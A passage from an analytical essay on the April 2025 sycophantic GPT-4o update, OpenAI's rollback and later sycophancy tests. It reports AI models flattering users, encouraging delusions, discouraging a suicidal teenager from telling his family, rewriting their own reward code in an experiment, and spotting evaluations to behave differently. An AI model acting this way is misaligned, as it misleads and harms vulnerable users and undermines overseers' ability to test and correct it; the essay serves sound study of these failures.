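The comparison has limits. The participants were all in the United States, and they reported whether they would return to the AI, not whether they did. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Part of the effect may therefore come from people disliking criticism. The replies were also typical of commercial chatbots and less extravagant than HH's. Flattery as crude as HH's might have put people off, although the A/B result suggests that on average it didn't.

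Another result is relevant to the concern about HH's tone: warm and machine-like replies had much the same effect on people's judgment of the conflict. The effect depended on whether the reply endorsed their behaviour. If that holds for ChatGPT, toning down HH's language could have left much of the harm in place.

Like a thumbs rating, an A/B test is done too early to record many consequences of bad advice. Counting return visits does not solve this, since a person may come back because the model was useful or because they have started to depend on it.

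Averages hide harm that is severe but rare. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, 350,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 would show such signs, but a hypothetical A/B test that gave a new model to 100,000 people would include only about 70 such users.

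Suppose 70% of users approved of the old model, and all 70 of these vulnerable users disapprove of the new one. If approval rises by one percentage point among everyone else, overall approval still rises by about 0.95 points. In practice the rise could be even larger, because a person whose delusion the model has just confirmed may well click thumbs-up.

OpenAI could look for harmful replies directly instead of relying on ratings, but the numbers would still be small. If the share of the 70 who received a harmful reply rose from 10% to 15%, the count would go from 7 people to 10 or 11, and chance could easily produce that difference. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) acknowledges that problems of this kind are so rare, and A/B tests so small, that the measurements have "wide error bars". (A system card is a developer's published report of a model's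 safety results.) To find such failures before launch, developers need offline tests full of deliberately difficult conversations.

### The test OpenAI did not have

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, as quoted by Georgetown Law, included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". Researchers at the company were studying related problems, including mirroring (copying a user's manner) and emotional reliance, but OpenAI had not yet added that work to its checks before launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that staff had also begun to develop sycophancy tests, and that some AI experts were astounded to learn that OpenAI didn't already have one. Its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022, and Sharma and colleagues had published theirs in 2023.

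An existing sycophancy test might not have caught the problem. Most earlier research measured whether a model agreed with explicit claims, such as a wrong answer to a factual question. HH's worst replies praised people's plans and approved of their decisions, which Cheng and colleagues call social sycophancy. This is harder to test for because there is often no fact to check the reply against. A model can even flatter a user by disagreeing with them. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong", the sycophantic answer may be that they did what was right for them.

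Social sycophancy was also widespread. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models, including GPT-4o, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. A test that only required HH to be no worse than its competitors might therefore have been easy to pass.

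But HH was plainly sycophantic. OpenAI could have written a few dozen terrible business plans and reckless decisions, given them to HH and to the version it was replacing, and counted how often each approved. Even this rough test would probably have shown a difference and given the uneasy testers a number to cite alongside the A/B result.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has done since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality would count as reasons to block a launch. The company committed itself to acting on indirect measurements or testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", which is exactly what it had failed to do with HH. It also promised:

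- an additional "alpha" phase, in some cases, for users who opt in to try a model before launch;
- more weight for hands-on testing in the final decision;
- better offline evaluations and A/B tests, including tests of whether models follow the Model Spec;
- announcements of even subtle updates, with an explanation of their known limitations.

The clearest sign that OpenAI followed through is the sycophancy test reported in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August with the model that replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default. On fixed conversations chosen because they could elicit a bad response, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI also looked for sycophancy in a random sample of replies from early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The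 A/B tests now measured whether the model flattered users as well as whether they liked it, which fixed a real weakness.

However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. That is a sensible way to reduce flattery, but a model can learn to exploit a grader's mistakes. If it does, a test with a similar grader would make the model look less sycophantic than it is. OpenAI did not say whether it used the same grader in training and in the test.

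The new test also did not cover some related problems. In October 2025 OpenAI created tests for two of them: unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and conversations with users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the version of GPT-5 that had been the default since August complied with OpenAI's policies in only 27.3% of its replies in the mental-health test and 50.7% in the emotional-reliance test. An updated version scored 92.6% and 97.6%.

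OpenAI had built these tests from cases that its models were handling badly, so low initial scores were expected and do not show how the models perform in ordinary conversations. Even so, a few months after HH, the company had launched another model with a serious weakness it had no test for. It has since added both tests to its standard checks before release.

OpenAI's sycophancy results are now harder for outsiders to follow. The company reported no sycophancy score for GPT-5.1 in November 2025 or for the new default models it released in August 2026, though it may still run the test internally. It did publish results for emotional reliance and mental health, but Willison complained in *GPT-5.1 system card addendum* of "vanishingly little detail" about what those tests contain.

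It is harder to judge whether OpenAI has kept its promise to block launches. The promise did not require OpenAI to hold back every model that got worse on some measure, but a later release shows how it has weighed such results. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, both in the offline test and, with low statistical confidence, in early measurements on real users. OpenAI released the model and said it was investigating.

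The second case is closer to April 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of its replies complied with OpenAI's policies, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes the drop as statistically significant but says tests with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring the model and investigate why the results differed.

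This decision was better informed than the one about HH. OpenAI had a specific test, published the bad result and checked real conversations for harmful replies as well as user satisfaction. The new model also did better than two earlier versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 83.9% and 85.2%. But OpenAI itself says that tests with real users are imprecise when the harm is rare. As with HH, the company had a warning, or at least a reason for doubt, from an offline test and went ahead after reassuring results from users.

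OpenAI has held back work for other reasons. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the company paused parts of its work on a model called Astra over concerns about its abilities in cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment evaluations that can block even the company's own staff from using a model. OpenAI also tightened its controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. These cases don't show that OpenAI has ever delayed a chatbot over its personality, although outsiders might not hear about it if it had.

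There is little evidence of the opt-in alpha phase. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT Agent upgrades powered by new Alpha models* reported that a list of "Alpha models" appeared briefly in ChatGPT in September 2025. This suggests OpenAI was testing unreleased versions under that name, but the list seems to have appeared by accident, and users had not opted in.

OpenAI has since done better at announcing updates. In its August 2026 results, it listed the May and June updates to GPT-5.5 Instant separately and compared the new models with each. It published no comparable results for HH, and users had to work out from their own conversations what had changed.

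## Whether the model did what it was trained to do

A test can show that a model flatters users without showing why training made it do so. The cause matters for judging how hard alignment is, because some causes are much easier to fix than others.

People have explained the April update in three ways. OpenAI's explanation amounts to reward misspecification, in which the model learned what the company rewarded, but the reward was wrong. Others see misgeneralisation, in which training produces drives or behaviour that the reward did not specify. A more cynical explanation is that OpenAI wanted people to use ChatGPT more and got a model that achieved this.

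Misspecification and misgeneralisation can produce the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a well-known example in which an AI agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. The reward was correct, so this was misgeneralisation. If the designers had rewarded moving right, the agent would have behaved the same way, but the fault would have been misspecification. Someone has to move the coin to tell the two cases apart.

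### A faulty reward

OpenAI had written down how it wanted its models to behave. In the Model Spec dated 11 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) told them to assume by default that a user's long-term goals include "learning, self-improvement, and truth-seeking". In one example, a user asks whether it is bad to take fentanyl twice a week. The approved reply explains the danger of overdose and suggests talking to a healthcare provider, without condemning the user.

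If OpenAI's diagnosis is right, the remedy is a better reward, because users' ratings do not measure long-term goals. OpenAI wrote that more comprehensive signals produce better models, though it called choosing the right set of signals "a difficult question".

This is fairly encouraging for alignment as long as people can recognise bad behaviour, because engineers can then correct the reward and retrain the model. It is less encouraging for systems that surpass their evaluators, except on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematical proofs.

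Emmett Shear, who had briefly run OpenAI in 2023, also blamed the reward but did not think a better mixture of signals would be enough. He argued that reinforcement learning can find an easy shortcut to whatever it rewards. This did not worry him when the reward came from solving mathematics problems, where the shortcut might be an unsound answer that passes the test. But if the reward comes from users, he wrote, the model "will TRY TO HACK OUR MINDS". He wanted OpenAI to stop using reward signals from users.

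The experiments by Williams and colleagues with simulated users support him, but a model does not have to "try". Their models produced manipulative replies through random sampling, and training reinforced the ones that were rated highly, so manipulation could grow without any plan.

Williams and colleagues also expected the problem to extend beyond users, because paid annotators and AI graders make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. But the model usually has no information about the annotator who will grade it, so it cannot tailor its replies to that person. Giving up user ratings would therefore reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

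### The argument that ChatGPT knew better

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent pessimists about alignment, think the problem is more fundamental than the reward. They argue this in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that ChatGPT readily says it should not drive people towards psychosis, and can describe how to avoid doing so. Yet when users drifted into grandiose ideas, it told them they were brilliant and encouraged them further. Ignorance therefore cannot explain the behaviour, and they conclude that a model can understand what is good without being motivated to do it. In their words, "you don't get what you train for". They think training produces "brittle proxies" of the intended goal, which will diverge from it as systems become more capable.

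One of their cases is Allan Brooks, who became delusional while talking to a chatbot and recovered partly by consulting a different one. The second chatbot, encountering the story for the first time, quickly recognised the claims as ungrounded. But New York Times journalists who tested it found that it could also start encouraging delusions.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare ChatGPT to a man called John. John agrees that inflaming psychosis is bad, and that telling people on the verge of psychosis that they are geniuses would inflame it. He then tells his friends in this state that they are geniuses. Some of them might have become psychotic anyway, and John may help many other people, but Yudkowsky and Soares would still urge people not to give him great power. They do not claim that ChatGPT was strategically causing as much psychosis as it could. It did not, for example, ask a rich user to pay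 vulnerable people to chat with it.

The analogy leaves out what John gets for his compliments. If his friends paid him for each one, his behaviour would be easy to explain. OpenAI had been training ChatGPT on users' approval. A model trained this way can learn to give sound answers to questions about psychosis and flattering answers to people who are developing it, if each kind of answer scores highly in its own setting. In that case, the model did what OpenAI trained it to do, even though OpenAI didn't want this behaviour.

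Williams and colleagues found that a model's principles can do little to restrain it. They took a model trained on ratings from simulated therapy users and let it write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost never reasoned its way out of giving harmful advice. Its reasoning had adapted to the advice that the ratings rewarded, and nearly always justified that advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation.

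Whether the April update supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that you don't get what you train for depends on what "train for" means. If it means what the developers intended, the update is a good example, but so is every other case of a misspecified reward. If it means what the reward favoured, the update looks more like a counterexample. To show that even a correct reward would fail, Yudkowsky and Soares need cases in which a model did something its reward did not favour.

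Long conversations may provide some evidence that the model did not do what it was trained to do. A user who rates a single reply is not judging the effect of hundreds of encouraging messages. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI acknowledged, after a lawsuit in August 2025, that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. If safety training worked in short exchanges but weakened in long ones, it failed to generalise.

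The warning about giving John power also holds despite the objection, because a man who encourages his friends' delusions for money is no safer to put in charge than one who does it for free.

### A commercial choice

In *ChatGPT's Excessive Sycophancy Has Set Off Everyone's Alarm Bells*, a newsletter published during the rollback, Romero (2025) concluded that the flattery was "partly intentional and partly not". He thought OpenAI wanted to keep users coming back, much as the companion app Character.AI had done with teenagers. He argued that most people enjoy flattery as long as they can mistake it for honesty, and that OpenAI's error was to make it obvious. But he saw no sign of such an intention in the old system prompt, and thought the extreme behaviour probably came from an unforeseen combination of factors.

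OpenAI certainly cared about retention, and HH, the April update, had done well on that measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This shows how much usage mattered to the company, but it happened six months after the update, so it doesn't show what anyone intended in April.

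OpenAI's own rules discouraged sycophancy, which is evidence that it didn't make the model sycophantic on purpose. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, cites the April update as a case where a model did not. But a company can publish a rule and ignore it. Outsiders also cannot check the commitment in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) to train models for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI's actions are more informative. It withdrew a version that had done well on its usage measures, although public outcry had made that version harder to keep. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied.

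A more plausible version of the commercial explanation is that nobody wanted flattery, but managers selected for it by favouring the model that brought people back most often. This would also be misspecification, but at the level of the company, with managers optimising for usage figures as the reward.

If commercial goals fully explained the incident, it would provide little evidence about whether alignment is technically hard. It might even suggest that training is good at producing what a company asks for. Better training methods would not help, because the problem would be what companies ask for.

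### How to tell the explanations apart

One way to tell the explanations apart is to look for flattery in situations where it would not have earned a good rating. A tester could ask for harsh criticism and see whether the model still praised the work, or have it write reports that only another program would read. The explanations also imply different results when engineers correct the reward.

| Explanation | Where flattery should appear | What should happen after retraining with a better reward |
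|---|---|---|
| Reward misspecification | Where raters approve of it | It fades |
| Misgeneralisation | Also where raters would object or nobody rates | It may persist in situations that training does not cover |
| Commercial choice | Where it keeps people using the product | It fades only as far as the company's usage goals allow |

OpenAI has not published such a comparison for HH, and outsiders no longer have access to the model. The well-known screenshots came from ChatGPT conversations, where OpenAI collects ratings, so they are consistent with misspecification, though they don't rule out misgeneralisation.

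Højmark and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, have since developed a way to detect one particular kind of misgeneralisation. They call it reward-seeking: the model pursues whatever it believes its grader rewards. The researchers train two copies of a model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents state that graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. For the other copy, they reverse the two preferences. The researchers then measure how often each copy uses the style:

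grader gap = rate when the grader favours the style − rate when the grader favours its opposite

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader over the other authority when they conflict. The team tested several stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. At a late stage, even the model's honesty in some tests depended heavily on whether it had learned that graders reward honesty.

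The same method could have helped explain HH's flattery. If HH had flattered less after learning that graders penalise flattery, it would have been seeking reward, whereas if it had flattered just as much, flattery would have been more like a habit. GPT-4o and o3 were trained differently, so the o3 result does not show which was true of HH.

### How sycophancy spreads in experiments

Researchers have also trained models to be sycophantic in narrow settings and checked whether their behaviour changed in others. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one version of a scenario consistently carried over to other versions, and often to different scenarios.

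*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known experiment on whether flattery leads to worse behavior. They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at in increasingly serious ways, from echoing a user's politics to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its own reward. It rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, though they had never trained it to. A model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000 trials. Williams and colleagues pointed out that the result required a carefully crafted series of tasks and that the tampering was very rare.

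Training on sycophancy alone seems to have milder effects. Earlier research had found "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, made it behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested for a similar effect in openly available models trained on sycophantic answers, measuring truthfulness, compliance with harmful requests, willingness to lie and general values. Misalignment rose by less than five percentage points.

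The sycophantic models became better at recognising signs of a test. Baek and colleagues first trained the models to add a specific kind of annotation to their code when they detected signs of an evaluation, then gave them prompts written in the style of AI researchers or ordinary users. The models distinguished the two styles better after sycophancy training, and the improvement was clear in three of the four. A sycophantic model might therefore behave differently when a user sounds like a researcher, which would make it harder to test.

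Research on persona vectors suggests one way that sycophancy could spread. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait or role. Researchers can strengthen or weaken the trait by adjusting activity along that direction. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that, in one model, vectors for general critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a vector made specifically to reduce it. In another model, the figure was 98%. If sycophancy depends partly on a model's general character, training that shifts the character could affect many situations at once. The study did not test whether these vectors also affect other kinds of misalignment.

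A model can also become more sycophantic even when its training examples contain no sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 3, a model with openly published training data. One stage of its training used pairs of replies to teach the model to favour the better one. In about half the pairs, a large model wrote the preferred reply and a much smaller model wrote the rejected one.

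The researchers asked the model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to its answers in 11 ways. The model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before this stage of training and 32% of the time afterwards.

The examples, if anything, discouraged agreement with falsehoods. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was preferred 10.6% of the time. The sycophancy came from the difference between the two models that wrote the replies. The large one gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one, and OLMo picked up this difference from replies that had nothing to do with objections. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were swapped to favour the small model's replies. Filtering out up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect.

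This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares describe, because the developers got behaviour that nobody would have predicted from reading their examples. But it has a fairly simple mathematical explanation. The reward that best accounts for the preferences in those pairs is:

reward = ln(probability that the large model writes the reply ÷ probability that the small model writes it)

Training therefore favoured whatever was more typical of the large model, including giving in to objections. The result would count as misgeneralisation judging by the examples alone, but given the formula it could also be called a misspecified reward. Blank and colleagues studied only small models and one kind of sycophancy, so their result does not show that GPT-4o became sycophantic in this way.

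OpenAI has found the effects of a reward spreading in its own products. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the company's models had started mentioning goblins and gremlins. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, OpenAI had unknowingly given higher scores to metaphors about such creatures. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI had applied the reward only to that personality, yet during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without the personality. The company also found many such mentions in the examples it used to train GPT-5.5, a later model that never had the Nerdy personality and mentioned goblins even more.

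The goblin references began with a faulty reward and then spread to places where OpenAI had not applied it. Flattery could spread in a similar way. If engineers train a new model on replies from a flattering one, the new model may also flatter users, even after the engineers stop using the ratings that first encouraged flattery.

### Which facts each explanation fits

Misspecification best explains the surge in sycophancy in late April, which followed the addition of the user-feedback signal. It can also explain how ChatGPT could describe a harm while causing it.

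The commercial explanation fits the decision to launch better than the training. OpenAI had a rule against flattery and quickly withdrew the update, so it is unlikely that anyone ordered the behaviour.

Misgeneralisation fits the failures in long conversations, and it may have contributed to some of HH's worst replies. In its first explanation, OpenAI noted that desirable qualities such as supportiveness can have unintended side effects. In one example from the April Model Spec, the approved reply shares a user's excitement about getting into law school, while a reply that asks whether the user feels ready for the work is marked as a violation. A model that applied the same lesson to someone who had proudly stopped taking medication would be misgeneralising from a sensible rule. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the ratings could also explain such a reply. For now, OLMo and the goblins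 are better evidence than HH that training can produce behaviour developers never meant to reward.

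## What happened to sycophancy after the rollback

OpenAI withdrew HH within a week, but ChatGPT went on flattering people for months, partly because the version that replaced HH was sycophantic too.

### The version OpenAI restored

OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back to GG, the version from late March 2025. OpenAI said only that it had gone back to the previous version, but its *Model Release Notes*, a dated record of model changes, list 27 March as the last GPT-4o update before 25 April.

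*The User Is Always… a Genius!* named a version from November 2024 instead. The mistake may come from how OpenAI labels models in its API, which outside developers use to access them. Developers can choose a version with a fixed date in its name, but OpenAI had added the March version only as "chatgpt-4o-latest" and planned to add a dated copy in the following weeks. Anyone looking for the newest dated GPT-4o from before HH would probably have found the November one. Going back that far would also have undone a January update that extended GPT-4o's training data from November 2023 to June 2024.

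eWeek suggested that the whole problem stemmed from the March update. The surge came with HH, although the March version flattered people too. When OpenAI credited the restored version with "more balanced behavior", it was comparing it with HH.

There were signs of trouble before HH. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had not seen this behaviour before. Some of these emails may have been about a version even older than GG, which came out only on 27 March. OpenAI had been judging updates partly by what users liked since at least August 2024, when it released a version of GPT-4o that users "tend to prefer" and wrote that it was still working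 out how to measure changes in behaviour in detail.

The version of GPT-4o that the rollback restored remained the default for about 100 days, until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August. It ran with a revised system prompt, and the release notes mention no other change to its personality in that time. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the withdrawn version with the restored one, so outsiders cannot tell how much sycophancy the rollback removed.

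### Tests in 2025

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who had led its tests for dangerous capabilities, raised this problem on 8 May in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025). He thought OpenAI should certainly have tested for sycophancy, but wondered what the tests would have shown. He feared that preventing misbehaviour might be "way harder than today's world can manage".

That summer OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results in August. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* reports that several models were sycophantic. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 tended to agree with users who seemed delusional, especially as conversations grew longer. So the problem extended beyond GPT-4o and OpenAI, and Anthropic's sycophancy test had not been enough to prevent it.

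In the offline test that OpenAI reported with GPT-5, the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052, about a third as sycophantic as GPT-4o. A version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering did slightly better, at 0.040. In the launch announcement, which Yudkowsky and Soares quote in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, OpenAI said sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. OpenAI had added training examples that would normally lead a model to agree too readily, and taught GPT-5 not to.

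OpenAI used "the most recent GPT-4o model" as its baseline, presumably the version restored by the rollback. If so, about one in seven of that version's replies was sycophantic on prompts OpenAI chose because they might provoke sycophancy. This is the closest thing to a published measurement of how much sycophancy remained after the rollback.

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote on 19 August, 12 days after GPT-5 launched, that ChatGPT was still "obsequious and flattering". That can be true even if GPT-5 is less sycophantic, because a model that flatters people about a third as often will still produce plenty of examples when hundreds of millions of people use it.

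Outside researchers found that GPT-5 handled mental health crises better than GPT-4o. In October, the advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and tailored its advice to the condition. But it missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. MIT researchers also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises, though it still responded poorly to users who felt addicted to chatbots.

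OpenAI updated GPT-5 again on 3 October after working with more than 170 mental health experts. It reported that this work led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards. This measure overlaps with sycophancy, since a reply can fall short by encouraging a delusion, but a reply can also fall short by missing signs of distress or not suggesting professional help.

### Tests in 2026

The largest published study of sycophancy in real conversations is Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from separate users, and identified roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It then used an automated grader to assess sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as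 they deserved, and spoke frankly.

Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Relationship conversations made up 12% of the total and about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude would agree that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or help someone read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

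Pushback from users seems to have made Claude more sycophantic. It was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they did not. Users also pushed back more often about relationships than about other subjects.

Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships for training. Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles. The company then tested its new models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Each new model had to continue from the earlier version's replies as if they were its own, which made sycophancy harder to avoid. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship advice, and it also improved on other subjects.

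That result is encouraging, but Anthropic cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many other things changed between the models. The choice of conversations may also have exaggerated the improvement. If the test included conversations that Opus 4.6 had already handled badly, it would make that model look worse than a fresh sample would.

Anthropic collected the real conversations through its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which send the company the conversation along with the rating. OpenAI had used ratings as a reward in training HH, but in Anthropic's test a separate grader judged the replies, so users' approval did not determine the score.

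Improvement from one model to the next is not guaranteed. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of three generations of Google's Gemini models, found that sycophancy became less common overall, but that progress on safety was uneven. When the models were sycophantic, they seemed to lose more accuracy with each generation, as the correlation between sycophancy and lost accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.41 to 0.50. Prompts that fished for personal praise produced the worst results, with an average severity of 3.27, compared with 1.72 for prompts proposing something unethical, which suggests that a model can learn to refuse harmful requests and still flatter users who want praise.

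In September 2026, researchers published two tests of how models hold up under sustained pressure. In *SPINE* (2026), a simulated user cross-examines the model for up to 25 turns. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tried to make the pressure more like everyday conversation. They wrote 500 scenarios in which a simulated user sends five messages, adapting each one to the model's replies. The user might repeat a request, mention their seniority or say how upset they are.

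Pulipaka and colleagues scored sycophancy separately from empathy. Suppose a user believes that the earth is flat and says that friends have just humiliated them for it. A sycophantic model agrees that the earth is flat to make the user feel better. A model that corrects the user but ignores the humiliation would pass a test of sycophancy alone. The researchers wanted a model to say plainly that the earth is round and acknowledge that the experience was painful.

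Researchers tested eight widely used models and found that they tended to give in to users under sustained pressure. Telling the models to put accuracy first made them cold and dismissive instead. Developers therefore still face a trade-off between honesty and warmth, at least when they try to fix sycophancy with a simple instruction.

### Which figures can be compared

The published percentages look like a series, but they measure different things.

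| Source | What the figure counts | Conversations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Sycophantic replies | Fixed prompts that could elicit them | 14.5% for GPT-4o, 5.2% for GPT-5 |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Sycophantic replies | Random sample of ordinary use | 69–75% fewer than with GPT-4o |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Conversations containing sycophancy | Real requests for personal guidance | 9% |

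The last column does not show that sycophancy rose after GPT-5, since the two companies tested different models on different kinds of conversation. Results from *FIGS* are even harder to compare with these, because Pulipaka and colleagues made their test deliberately hard. They built two versions of each scenario and, when a DeepSeek model failed only one, kept that one. They also marked a model as failing for a single bad clause, or for refusing to change its mind when the user gave good evidence.

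Measuring sycophancy per conversation also gives higher rates than measuring it per reply. If 2% of a model's replies were sycophantic, and each reply were independent, about 10% of conversations with five replies would contain at least one sycophantic reply. Anthropic's 9% could therefore reflect a lower rate per reply than OpenAI's 5.2%. OpenAI's figures for ordinary use don't help with this comparison because the company reported only the percentage drop, not the rates.

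Researchers also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Some tests of social sycophancy treat comforting language as a sign of it, while Pulipaka and colleagues score such language separately. Yes-or-no verdicts also lose information about severity. In *The Granularity Gap*, they left 71% of the variation in severity unexplained, so two models with the same failure rate could differ greatly in how bad their failures were.

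*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tested four companies' models with the same 1,000 prompts through both their chat interfaces and their APIs, and found that sycophancy differed between the two. One of its measures used pairs of prompts that described a conflict from opposite sides, to see whether a model would take the user's side both times. Outside tests often use the API because it is easy to automate, so their results may not describe what people see in ChatGPT.

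Models can be compared fairly only within a single test, as with GPT-4o and GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. These two comparisons show that a company can substantially reduce sycophancy from one model to the next, but not whether the models of late 2026 are less sycophantic than GPT-5 was.

### Harm to users

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. One of the three was Adam Raine, a California teenager who had been talking to ChatGPT about suicide since March 2025. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him practical information about a method. He took his own life in April. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and by late November the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The claims in these lawsuits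 are allegations, and the number of lawsuits is not evidence that ChatGPT caused the deaths.

HH can only have played a small part in these harms, because it was available for less than a week and Raine's conversations began weeks before its release. Yudkowsky and Soares, who collected press reports of people becoming delusional while using chatbots, noted that most of the cases happened well after 28 April. If GPT-4o contributed to them, it did so mostly through versions that OpenAI had considered good enough to keep.

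Discouraging a suicidal teenager from confiding in his family is a failure of the safeguards for such conversations, whether or not it is also sycophancy.

It is hard to tell how often ChatGPT caused a crisis. Some people would have become ill anyway, and people who are becoming ill may spend more time talking to a chatbot. Before the April update, OpenAI and MIT had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use could harm people, unhappy people could use ChatGPT more, or both could be true.

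Some individual cases make a causal role more plausible. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a woman who had been managing her schizophrenia successfully until ChatGPT persuaded her that the diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop her medication. She then had a crisis. The path from the advice to the harm is clear, although the account comes from the press, not a clinical study. Other people in the cases Yudkowsky and Soares collected had no known history of mental illness.

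OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This includes everyone with such signs, whatever the cause, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT contributed. Yudkowsky and Soares say that around 3% of people have a psychotic episode at some point in their lives. At that rate, 24 million of ChatGPT's users would have one even if the chatbot had no effect.

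The estimate also can't show what GPT-4o did, because OpenAI made it from conversations it analysed after GPT-5's release. In the spring of 2025 the company was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of psychological distress. It has published no earlier figure to show whether such signs became more common with HH or GG, or less common with GPT-5.

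OpenAI may have underestimated how many people were at risk. Altman wrote of "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5–15% of the population, are among the most vulnerable to constant validation. Most of them will never have a psychotic episode, but a chatbot could still strengthen their false beliefs. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues make this more credible, because sycophantic replies made even ordinary participants more certain that they were right. It would be unethical to run a similar experiment to test whether a chatbot causes psychosis.

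Taken together, the evidence makes it likely that GPT-4o worsened some people's crises. It does not support any estimate of how many.

### Losing GPT-4o, twice

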